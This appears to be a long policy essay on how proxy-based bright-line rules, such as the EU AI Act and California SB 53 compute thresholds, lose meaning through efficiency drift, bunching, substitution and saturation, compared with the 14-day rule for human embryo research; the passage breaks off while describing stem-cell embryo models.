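# Regulatory thresholds that rest on proxies, and how technology erodes them

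## Bright lines, proxies and the thresholds now applied to AI

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on any company whose general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots, took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Every company offering a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Above that threshold, the company must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce "systemic" risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm), report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to a law firm's client alert, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

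The operations used in training do no harm themselves, but lawmakers count them because they care about what the finished model can do. According to *Recital 111*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, systemic risks come from particularly high capabilities, and when the Act took effect the amount of computation used in training was "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Lawmakers want to govern capability, the target, but they draw the line on computation, a proxy they can measure.

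A bright line, or threshold, is a rule that applies in full on one side of a stated value and not on the other. If the threshold is 10^25 training operations, a model trained with 1.01 × 10^25 crosses it and a near-twin trained with 0.99 × 10^25 does not, although no user could tell them apart. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an official summary, describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". That is an accurate statement of intent, but a company that wants to know how the Act applies to its model will still start by counting operations.

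Using the computation threshold to identify risky models requires inferring capability from computation and risk from capability, and either inference can fail. The recital also defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever somebody releases a better model, while the threshold stays the same until somebody changes it.

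Any threshold based on a proxy will miss some things it should catch and catch some things it should not. A threshold on training compute can miss a model that was trained with little compute but can help a novice make a pathogen. It can also catch a model that used 3 × 10^25 operations inefficiently and is weaker than its smaller rivals. Raising the threshold exempts more harmless models but also more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, a regulator needs a better proxy or a further review of cases near the threshold.

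California's legislature acknowledged the problem in its own AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which sets a threshold ten times higher. In the bill's findings, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature stated the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It knowingly accepted that the threshold may miss dangerous models, conceding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need more legislation.

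The EU made its threshold more flexible, so it is somewhat less of a bright line than the number suggests. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but the company can try to rebut this by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

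### Operations, training and inference

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The total number of operations is usually called "compute." *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the operations used in training to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, a chip's operations per second correspond to the car's speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the rate of a good AI chip, would need more than 300 years to perform 10^25. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would need about twelve days.

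Developers use these operations in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it and picks up general knowledge in the process. Developers then refine the model. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring process rewards the model's good outputs. The last stage is inference, which means running the finished model to answer a user. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but answering hundreds of millions of users can take far more in total than training did.

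The journal article describes the refining stages as needing far less compute than pretraining. This was a fair description of earlier models, but developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning. On paper, the two laws already allow for this. The EU's total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as pretraining, and California's includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. (The section on training compute covers how the counting is done in practice.) Neither law counts inference. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) considers this omission increasingly serious, because developers can now make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

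Researchers have found a fairly smooth relation between training compute and a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text it has not seen. The relation between compute and practical abilities is rougher. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic until performance jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, and that the underlying skill grows gradually. The journal article argues in response that all-or-nothing success is often what matters, since a sum is either right or wrong. On either view, compute gives a regulator a reasonable idea of a model's general strength but a poor idea of which dangerous ability has just become usable.

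### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long called the choice between a sharp line and a case-by-case judgment "rules versus standards". The best-known economic analysis of it is *Rules versus Standards*, a 1992 article by Louis Kaplow, a Harvard scholar of law and economics, which distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anybody acts, as when they ban driving above 55 miles an hour. They leave the content of a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, for a court or an official to settle afterwards. Somebody has to work out what counts as excessive in both cases, but the choice affects how many times they do it as well as when.

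A rule therefore costs more to write, because lawmakers must do the research in advance. A standard costs more every time anyone uses it, because each driver has to guess what a court would decide, and each court has to decide. Suppose a rule costs F more to write than a standard, and saves s at each use. Over n uses the rule is worth writing when

n × s > F.

Rules suit conduct that is common and repetitive better than conduct that is rare or varied, which is better governed by standards. Kaplow also argues that people who cannot easily find out what a standard demands will often guess wrong, so even a slightly crude rule may bring their conduct closer to what lawmakers want.

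Applied to AI, the test seems to favour a rule. Few companies can afford to train a model above 10^25 operations, but n also includes everyone below the line. A university laboratory or a small start-up uses the rule when it checks that it is exempt, which takes a minute, and such checks are probably most of the uses. The saving s is also large, because judging directly whether a model has dangerous capabilities requires experts to test it once it exists. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and an outsider can in principle verify the figure later.

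SB 53 nearly writes this argument into law. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, the law requires it to consider whether a developer can know before training that it will be covered, how simple it is to determine coverage, and whether outsiders can check the result. These factors all concern how easy the threshold is to apply. The department must separately keep the definitions accurate, and the two aims can conflict because the best measure of danger may well be slow, expensive and available only after training.

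The first argument against a rule is that if the technology keeps changing, lawmakers must repeatedly bear F, the cost of writing the rule, and n includes only the uses before the figure goes out of date. Companies can also stop just below a published number, and a single number leaves out much that a careful official would want to weigh. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model, the Act's criteria, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, have it consider the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the quality or size of the training data and the kinds of input the model accepts, alongside compute. The recital adds the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access.

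Kaplow's analysis somewhat weakens that last complaint, because how crude a law is and when its content is decided are separate matters. Lawmakers can write a rule with twenty conditions, and an official can apply a standard crudely. The 10^25 threshold therefore produces errors for two reasons, that it is a single number and that the number was set years ago. Adding conditions would help only with the first.

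Most writers on compute thresholds take a position somewhere in between. The journal article recommends using the line as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, and Ansari calls it a useful pre-screen. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". Using thresholds this way is sensible, but it reduces the harm from only one of the two errors. If crossing the line means tests and paperwork, a company caught by mistake loses some time and money. But a dangerous model that stays below the line gets no further scrutiny unless an official has the power and the information to find it.

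### The thresholds in December 2026

The table lists the main thresholds used for AI. The last two differ from the others because they are based on what a model does in tests.

| Line | Proxy | Value | What crossing it triggers | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Cumulative training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; notice to the AI Office; evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force; AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
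| California SB 53, "frontier developer" | Training compute, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | More than 10^26 operations | A public transparency report with each new model; reports of critical safety incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53, "large frontier developer" | Training compute and annual revenue | As above, plus more than $500 million | Also a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | In force since 1 January 2026 |
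| New York RAISE Act | Training compute, with a test of the developer's size | More than 10^26 operations | Published safety framework; incident reports | Enacted; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training compute | More than 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| Company capability triggers | The company's own tests for a named dangerous ability | Each company sets its own | Stronger safeguards | Began as voluntary; SB 53 makes large developers publish and follow them |
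| Benchmark criteria | Score on a standard test | None set in Article 51 | Would help show high-impact capabilities | Named in the EU Act, without a cutoff score |

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the first compute threshold of this kind to take effect. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office, and the table includes no federal threshold to replace it.

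In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that postponed the AI Act's main requirements for "high-risk" AI systems but left Article 51 unchanged. As of 27 July 2026, the article still sets the threshold at 10^25 and allows the Commission to change it. Recital 112, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives a company two weeks to notify the AI Office once a model meets the threshold or the company learns that it will. Companies with models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement has begun for everyone else, and Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for companies whose models carry systemic risk.

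SB 53 has a more concrete target than the EU Act. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law uses compute as a proxy for danger, and revenue mostly as a proxy for whether a developer can afford to comply. But a new company with several billion dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a model above 10^26 operations and owe only the lighter set of duties. The law does apply early in development, since it covers anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use that much compute.

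The future of SB 53 is less settled than the threshold it sets. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treat implementation as still under way a year after the law passed. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that a litigation task force at the US Justice Department is targeting California's AI laws.

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 as a bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, counts Illinois alongside California and New York as states that have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for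 the most powerful models.

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls between them. The company that trains it has to notify the AI Office in Brussels and take on the full set of systemic-risk duties, unless it can rebut the presumption, but California does not class the model as a frontier model.

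## How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Neither the EU nor California has changed its compute threshold since adopting it. But developers keep building more capable models with the same number of operations, and companies can plan around a public threshold.

A fixed threshold can lose its connection to the capability it targets in four ways. Developers may learn to get more capability from each unit measured, so the same measurement indicates a more capable system (drift). They may stay just below the threshold (bunching), or reach the capability by a method that the measure doesn't count (substitution). The measure may also stop distinguishing strong systems from stronger ones (saturation). Drift would continue without a regulator, but companies bunch only because of the rule, so a remedy for one may not affect the other.

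### Drift

Researchers often describe a model's strength by its effective compute, the number of training operations multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses them. Write C for the operations, A for the efficiency in the year when lawmakers set the threshold, and g for the factor by which efficiency grows each year. After t years, effective compute is

E = C × A × g^t.

A law can limit C but has no hold on g. The strongest model that a company can train without crossing the line therefore gains g-fold in effective compute every year. With an illustrative g of 3, it has nine times the original effective compute after two years. The threshold loses a factor of ten in

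t = ln 10 / ln g

years, which is about 2.1 years when g is 3. By then a developer needs only 10^24 operations to match the model that lawmakers had in mind at 10^25, and falls well below the line.

*The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, concludes that regulators would have to lower a compute threshold as efficiency grows. Each reduction would subject more developers to regulation. It predicts that governing AI through compute would become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

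The argument so far assumes that lawmakers want to catch models above a fixed level of dangerous capability, for which the threshold can become too high over time. The EU's recital refers instead to the most advanced models of the day, and the same threshold becomes too low to single those out as training compute grows. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If the largest model used 10^25 operations when lawmakers chose that threshold, the largest model two years later would use 25 times as many, and a developer with a twentieth of the leader's compute would cross the threshold.

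Estimates of g vary widely. The most useful recent review is *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The error bars on the published estimates Ho collected run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had earlier arrived at a central estimate of 6. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale by combining scores from 38 tests, and assumed that

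capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where b stands for the quality of a developer's methods and data. Models built to one recipe share the same b, so the team could read k off three families of Meta's Llama models, and got 0.168 on average. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The three families gave rather different values of k, however, and the resulting estimates of g run from 1 to 50. On the same scale OpenAI's GPT-4 stood at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. At 0.3 units a year, the strongest model under a fixed compute threshold would cover that distance in about three and a half years.

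Other methods give different estimates of algorithmic progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* follows the cheapest model to reach each level of capability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, so it measures efficiency in use more than in training. Two papers give estimates at the low end. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), is based on experiments with small models. For *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach held data and model size fixed.

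| Estimate | g (per year) | Years for a fixed threshold to lose a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 1.0 |
| MIRI | 60 | 0.6 |

Some of this disagreement matters for fixed thresholds because better methods may help large training runs more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from small language models, measured how much more compute each model then needed to perform as well, and extrapolated the results to 2023 compute levels. Of a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, improvements that help equally at every size accounted for only about 2.6-fold. Nearly all the rest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer that underlies today's language models, and from better balancing model size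 and training data. Both changes help more as the run gets larger.

On this account, efficiency seemed to grow steadily partly because training runs kept getting larger. Runs below a fixed threshold cannot keep growing, so the headline g overstates the drift. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency at a constant 10^18 operations doubles about every 13 months, equivalent to a g of 1.9, and attributes almost all of that gain to the Transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while a developer has the compute to exploit them. In that case, capability at fixed compute levels off and the drift stops.

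The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, while the conclusions extend to training runs 100,000 times larger. The experiments also leave out most of the gains from better data, which may be the main source of progress. Models trained with similar amounts of compute can also be compared directly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI derives a g of 2 to 5 from comparisons of this kind. A g between 2 and 10 seems a reasonable range for lawmakers to plan with, and at those rates a fixed threshold would be off by a factor of ten after one to three and a half years.

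### Bunching

A company whose planned model would slightly exceed the threshold can train a slightly smaller one instead. It will shrink the model to the threshold if the value it gives up is less than the cost of crossing, which consists of the tests, the paperwork, the legal advice and the risk of fines.

Suppose, as an invented example, that K is $10 million and that each tenfold increase in training compute adds $100 million to a model's value, after training costs. A company planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations would lose about $8 million by stopping at 10^25 but avoid K, so it stops there and is about $2 million better off. A company planning 2 × 10^25 would lose about $30 million by stopping, so it crosses the line and pays K. Stopping and crossing cost the same at about 1.26 × 10^25. Companies that would otherwise have trained between the line and that point stop at the line instead,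 so runs cluster just below the line and leave a gap above it.

Because of drift, the same companies can also avoid crossing the threshold by waiting. With a g of 3, a company that waits about two and a half months can get the effective compute of a run of 1.26 × 10^25 operations from only 10^25.

Economists have studied this behaviour mostly in taxes, where they have records of millions of people. They distinguish a kink, where the tax rate on the next dollar rises, from a notch, where crossing a line raises the whole bill. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (2010), Emmanuel Saez found clear bunching in American tax returns at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners, but only among the self-employed. He also found some bunching at the income where people start to owe income tax, and none at the other kinks. The self-employed report their own income,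 whereas employees cannot easily choose what their employers report. Saez showed that a simple model of tax evasion could account for the pattern.

In a 2013 paper, Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem studied notches in Pakistan's income tax. In the range of incomes just above a notch, a taxpayer would take home more by earning less, so nobody who was paying attention and free to adjust should be there. Kleven and Waseem found large, sharp bunching below the notches, but most taxpayers in the ranges above them stayed where they were. They attributed this to frictions such as inattention and the difficulty of changing one's income.

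A compute threshold is a notch, since one operation too many brings on the full set of duties. Developers probably face fewer frictions in staying below it than Pakistani taxpayers do, because they choose the size of a training run months in advance, count the operations themselves and employ lawyers who know the threshold. But a company planning to use fifty times the threshold would lose far too much by shrinking its run, so bunching is a problem among mid-sized developers. Regulators will also find bunching harder to detect than tax authorities do, because a dozen companies are too few to reveal a cluster just below the threshold.

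Bunching partly serves the law's purpose, since the company trains a smaller model. But if a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations would have been dangerous enough to need testing, its slightly smaller replacement is nearly as dangerous, and nobody has to test it.

### Substitution

A company that bunches just below the threshold gives up some capability. It would rather keep the capability and lower only the proxy measurement, which it can do if the proxy doesn't count another way of getting the same result.

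Suppose a company wants a model as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^25 counted operations, and every 10^25 operations cost $50 million. An uncounted method gives the same improvement for 5% more. The company trains in the ordinary way up to the threshold of 10^25 operations and uses the uncounted method for the remaining two thirds, which costs $105 million instead of $100 million. It spends an extra $5 million to avoid a K of $10 million. The regulator sees a reading of 10^25 for a model that would ordinarily have needed three times as many operations.

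The 5% premium is unlikely to last, because engineers usually make a method cheaper as they use it more. Once the premium disappears, companies with no interest in avoiding the rule will use the method too. A limit on pretraining loss would have this weakness from the start, because loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that openly released reasoning models with the same loss still gained capability about half as fast as the best open models did.

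Computer scientists call the study of how people respond to a published test "strategic classification". *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. A school could select pupils by the number of books at home, but parents who know this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

The paper models this as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. Contestant sees the rule and may alter the measured features, at a cost, before Jury applies it. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will alter the features if doing so turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury wants to accept those who deserved it before they altered anything.

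For a broad class of costs, in which each state has its own price and moving up means paying the difference, Jury's best rule is a threshold on that price, raised by the most that Contestant would pay. Suppose the right cutoff is 50 books and no family will buy 20 or more to get a child in. The school sets the cutoff at 70. A family with 45 books would need 25 more and gives up, while a family with 55 buys 15 and gets in. The school now selects exactly the children it wanted.

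However, the family with 55 books deserved a place all along and had to buy 15 useless books to get it. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Dragan and colleagues (2018) use the term "social burden" for the least that a qualified person must spend to be accepted. They prove that this burden rises whenever an institution does better by guarding against gaming, and show that it can fall hardest on disadvantaged groups, as it would here on families for whom books are expensive.

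A regulator who lowers a compute threshold to anticipate gaming faces the same trade-off. Suppose companies can shift a fifth of their operations into some uncounted stage for less than K. To catch every run that uses more than 10^25 operations in total, the regulator must set the threshold at 8 × 10^24. A university consortium that trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, all of them counted, must then pay K or shift some operations into the uncounted stage itself, although lawmakers never meant the rule for models of that size.

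To find the right shift, the regulator also has to know how much it costs companies to avoid the threshold. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network and found that a little gaming was enough for it to beat a standard classifier, even when their cost estimate was somewhat off. But they prove that when costs lack the simple structure the method assumes, computing even a nearly optimal rule can be intractable. Regulators of a new technology are poorly placed to estimate these costs, since companies are still discovering routes the threshold doesn't count. A legislature also can't keep its rule secret, as a bank might with a credit score, because companies have to know whether the law applies to them.

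### Saturation

A threshold can also fail because the measure itself runs out. Ho and colleagues describe the score of a model on a test by an S-shaped curve,

score = σ(a × (m − d)),

where m is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty, a sets how steep the curve is, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A model whose capability matches the difficulty scores 50%. With an illustrative a of 4, a model one unit stronger scores 98%, and a model two units stronger scores 99.97%. Each of those steps is the same gain in capability, but the first adds 48 points and the second adds two.

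Leading models have gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale, so their scores on such a test would rise from half marks to nearly full marks in less than two years. Mistakes in a test's answer key can also keep the best possible score below 100%, and then the last few points reflect little besides noise.

A regulatory cutoff of 90% on this test would separate the strongest models from the rest in the first year. Two or three years later, every new model would score above 90%, and the rule would apply to all of them. Raising the cutoff to 99% would not help, because the scores would no longer show which models are much stronger than the others. Difficult tests have the opposite problem, since weak and very weak models all score close to zero, or close to 25% if they can guess among four answers.

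Training compute has no maximum, so a measure of it cannot saturate as a test can. A compute threshold can still stop distinguishing between developers once every serious one exceeds it, but a regulator can then raise the threshold, whereas a saturated test has to be replaced. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers have ways to replace the measure as well as update its value.

### Goodhart's law

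Many people would call all four mechanisms examples of Goodhart's law, which in its familiar form holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 about monetary policy that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down once officials start using it "for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

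*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses a narrower definition, in which someone's optimisation must cause the collapse. It distinguishes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional variant occurs whenever a proxy is imperfect. If the measure equals the goal plus random error, the cases with the highest readings also tend to have large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Every threshold has this flaw from the day lawmakers adopt it, and updating the number does not remove it.

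Saturation is close to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which the relation between measure and goal no longer holds at extreme values. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings no longer correspond to the damage.

In the causal variant, the regulator's own action changes the relation between the proxy and what it stands for. For example, someone who picks a windy site and covers it with windmills slows the wind there. A government that made computing power scarce might similarly give developers a reason to need less of it.

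Bunching and substitution belong to the adversarial variant, in which other people with their own goals respond to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a version named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which officials paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In their model, the person responding finds and changes some cause of the measure that the regulator had ignored, perhaps because it had never varied. A company does much the same thing when it moves work into a stage that isn't counted.

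Drift does not fit the definition at all. Even if no law mentioned compute, developers would want more capability for their money, and a given amount of compute would come to indicate a different level of capability. Lawmakers chose their threshold at one level of efficiency and overlooked that capability depends on efficiency as well as compute.

The damage done by avoiding a threshold depends on how far the measure can diverge from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that it depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large gaps occur. In the weak form of the law, optimizing the measure further does nothing for the goal, while in the strong form, which large gaps make more likely, it does harm. A compute threshold remains a rough guide if developers' uncounted ways to improve a model are worth at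 most a factor of two, but if a few are worth a factor of a hundred, the models just under the threshold may include some of the most dangerous ones.

A regulator who sees the threshold failing therefore needs to know whether developers are avoiding it deliberately. Drift reduces the compute that every developer needs, including those far from the threshold, while bunching appears only near it. To judge substitution, the regulator can check whether small developers, who have no reason to avoid the threshold, also use the uncounted method. If they do, developers are probably choosing the method because it works better.

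Audits and penalties achieve nothing when the technology changes for reasons unrelated to the threshold, so somebody has to revise the number or the measure on a regular schedule. If companies are deliberately avoiding the threshold, a revised number mostly gives them a new limit to stay under. The regulator does better to make crossing it less burdensome, count the route that the measure misses, or keep a power to designate models individually. Many cases will involve both kinds of change. Developers shifted compute to the stage when a model answers questions because this made their models better at hard problems, and they would have done so under any law, but a company just below 10^25 operations now has an additional reason to do it.

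## The 14-day rule for human embryos

The 14-day rule, which forbids scientists to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for longer than two weeks, is decades older than any threshold for AI. Britain has had it in law since 1990. Chan (2018) notes in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* that almost every country whose regulations specifically permit embryo research uses some version of it. The rule gave regulators little trouble for its first 25 years, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. Researchers can now grow embryos up to the limit. They can also build embryo-like structures from stem cells, and the rule may not cover these structures.

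### How the Warnock Committee chose a number

In 1978 doctors in England delivered the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which sperm fertilise an egg outside the body. In 1979 a US government advisory board proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research. In 1982 the British government appointed its own committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Nearly 300 organisations and specialists sent it evidence, and members of the public sent another 695 letters and submissions (Hammond-Browning, 2015, *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*).

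The committee considered how people ought to treat embryos, but declined to say when an embryo becomes a person. In 1984 it recommended that embryo research require a licence, that unlicensed research be a crime, and that nobody keep an embryo alive for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Some members published their dissent.

The committee's report, which Chan quotes, gave two biological grounds for the 14-day limit. The nervous system starts to form at around day 17, and the committee subtracted a few days to rule out any possibility of pain. The second ground was the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears at about two weeks and is the first visible sign of the body's axis. Gastrulation, when the embryo forms the layers of cells that later become its organs, begins with the streak. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* explains that the embryo can no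 longer split into twins after the streak appears. Before then, one embryo might still become two people, so it is hard to identify an individual whom the research would harm.

Neither ground leads to exactly 14 days. Somebody worried only about pain could have allowed 15 or 16. Warnock said that the committee had not chosen the number at random, but she defended it mainly as practical. She said that "everyone can count up to 14", as quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026), and that everyone can keep records. A laboratory technician can apply the rule without having an opinion on when life begins, and Kaplow's case for rules over standards rests on much the same point.

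MPs initially opposed the compromise. In February 1985 they voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned all experiments on IVF embryos, although it never became law. Some organisations that broadly supported Warnock complained that a 14-day limit was "arbitrary" and "rigid", and asked for one that could change as science advanced. Hammond-Browning credits Parliament's eventual change of position to scientists, who presented a united front while their religious opponents fragmented. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 made the limit law, introduced criminal penalties and created a licensing body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA).

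### The target, the marker and the date

The AI Act uses a compute threshold as a proxy for capability. The 14-day rule uses two proxies for moral status, which is roughly how much an embryo matters for its own sake. Because nobody can measure moral status, the committee chose a biological marker, the primitive streak, and then a calendar date as a proxy for that marker. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act uses both, allowing research until day 14 or until the streak appears, whichever comes first, as the HFEA explains. Researchers must therefore stop before day 14 if the streak appears early, and at day 14 even if it has not yet appeared.

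The 14-day limit still represents the marker well four decades after it was chosen. This is largely because the pace of human embryo development, unlike the performance of algorithms, has not changed.

The marker's connection to the target is much weaker. People who believe that an embryo has full moral status from conception object to research at any point in the 14 days. People who see the early embryo as a cluster of cells see nothing on day 15 that would change their minds. Gradualists, who believe that moral status grows as the embryo develops, have no reason to expect a jump when the streak appears. According to Chan, the committee never said there was one. It offered some assurance that no identifiable individual existed before day 14, without asserting that one existed afterwards. She reads the rule as a bargain between groups who were never going to agree about the target.

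No experiment could show that the 14-day limit is a week too early or too late. By contrast, if a model trained with little compute helped somebody build a weapon, regulators would learn that their compute threshold had missed it. The lack of such a test probably helped the 14-day rule last, because its supporters never had to explain a failure. But it also left people who later wanted to revise the number with no record of errors to guide them.

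### Reaching day 14

When Parliament passed the Act, researchers could not culture human embryos beyond five or six days, according to *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body. The legal limit was more than twice as long. In *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, Greely (2022) calls the limit a "truly academic issue" for most of its history.

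The obstacle was implantation, when the embryo attaches to the wall of the womb. A human embryo is ready to implant by about day 7, when it is a hollow ball of some 200 cells called a blastocyst. In 2016 two teams, at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York, reported growing human embryos past this stage by letting blastocysts attach to a laboratory dish instead. They built on earlier work with mouse embryos.

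Shahbazi and Pasque (2024), reviewing the field in *Early human development and stem cell-based human embryo models*, report that, without any maternal tissue, embryos cultured this way open the cavity that would become the amniotic sac, form a first yolk sac and begin to make the specialised cells of the placenta. Greely says the embryos developed for 12 or 13 days, while Chan says 13 or 14. Chan reports that both teams ended their experiments because of the 14-day rule.

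The technique was still far from routine. In *Biomedical and societal impacts of in vitro embryo models of mammalian development*, Moris, Alev and colleagues (2021) describe success rates as low and cite a 2020 experiment in which only about 20% of blastocysts developed that far. An embryo flattened against plastic also may not behave as it would in a womb.

Two teams stopping just short of the limit looks like bunching, but crossing it has different consequences from crossing an AI threshold. An AI developer can choose to cross and accept the extra duties, while a British scientist who crosses day 14 commits a crime, so nobody does. Researchers may even avoid permitted work close to the limit. Sarah Norcross, who directs the Progress Educational Trust (PET), a British charity, argues that the limit puts scientists off projects that come anywhere near day 14.

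The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) was the first major body to relax the 14-day limit. Many scientists and journals follow its guidelines, including in countries with no statute on embryos. The guidelines sort research into categories that range from exempt to forbidden, and they used to forbid culture past 14 days. In 2021 the society removed it from the forbidden category and suggested that reviewers consider such projects case by case, where national law allows them and the public broadly supports them. It set no new maximum, so in Kaplow's terms it replaced a rule with a standard. The change had no effect in Britain, where a criminal statute sets the limit.

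### Embryos without a first day

An embryo model is a structure grown from stem cells, without fertilisation, that imitates an embryo. The starting cells are pluripotent, meaning they can turn into any type of cell in the body. Under the right conditions they arrange themselves much as the cells of an embryo do. Chan points out that because no egg was fertilised, there is no "day zero" from which to count to 14.

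In June 2023 four research groups posted papers describing models of human embryos far more advanced than earlier ones. The model from Jacob Hanna's group at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel came closest to a real embryo. Live Science's *Most advanced lab-made human embryo models look like the real thing* describes how the team put stem cells into a "naive" state, from which they can produce any cell type, and then used chemicals to steer batches of them towards becoming the embryo, the placenta, the yolk sac and a surrounding membrane. When the team mixed the batches, about 1% of the resulting clumps organised themselves into balls with the structure of an embryo about 14 days old.

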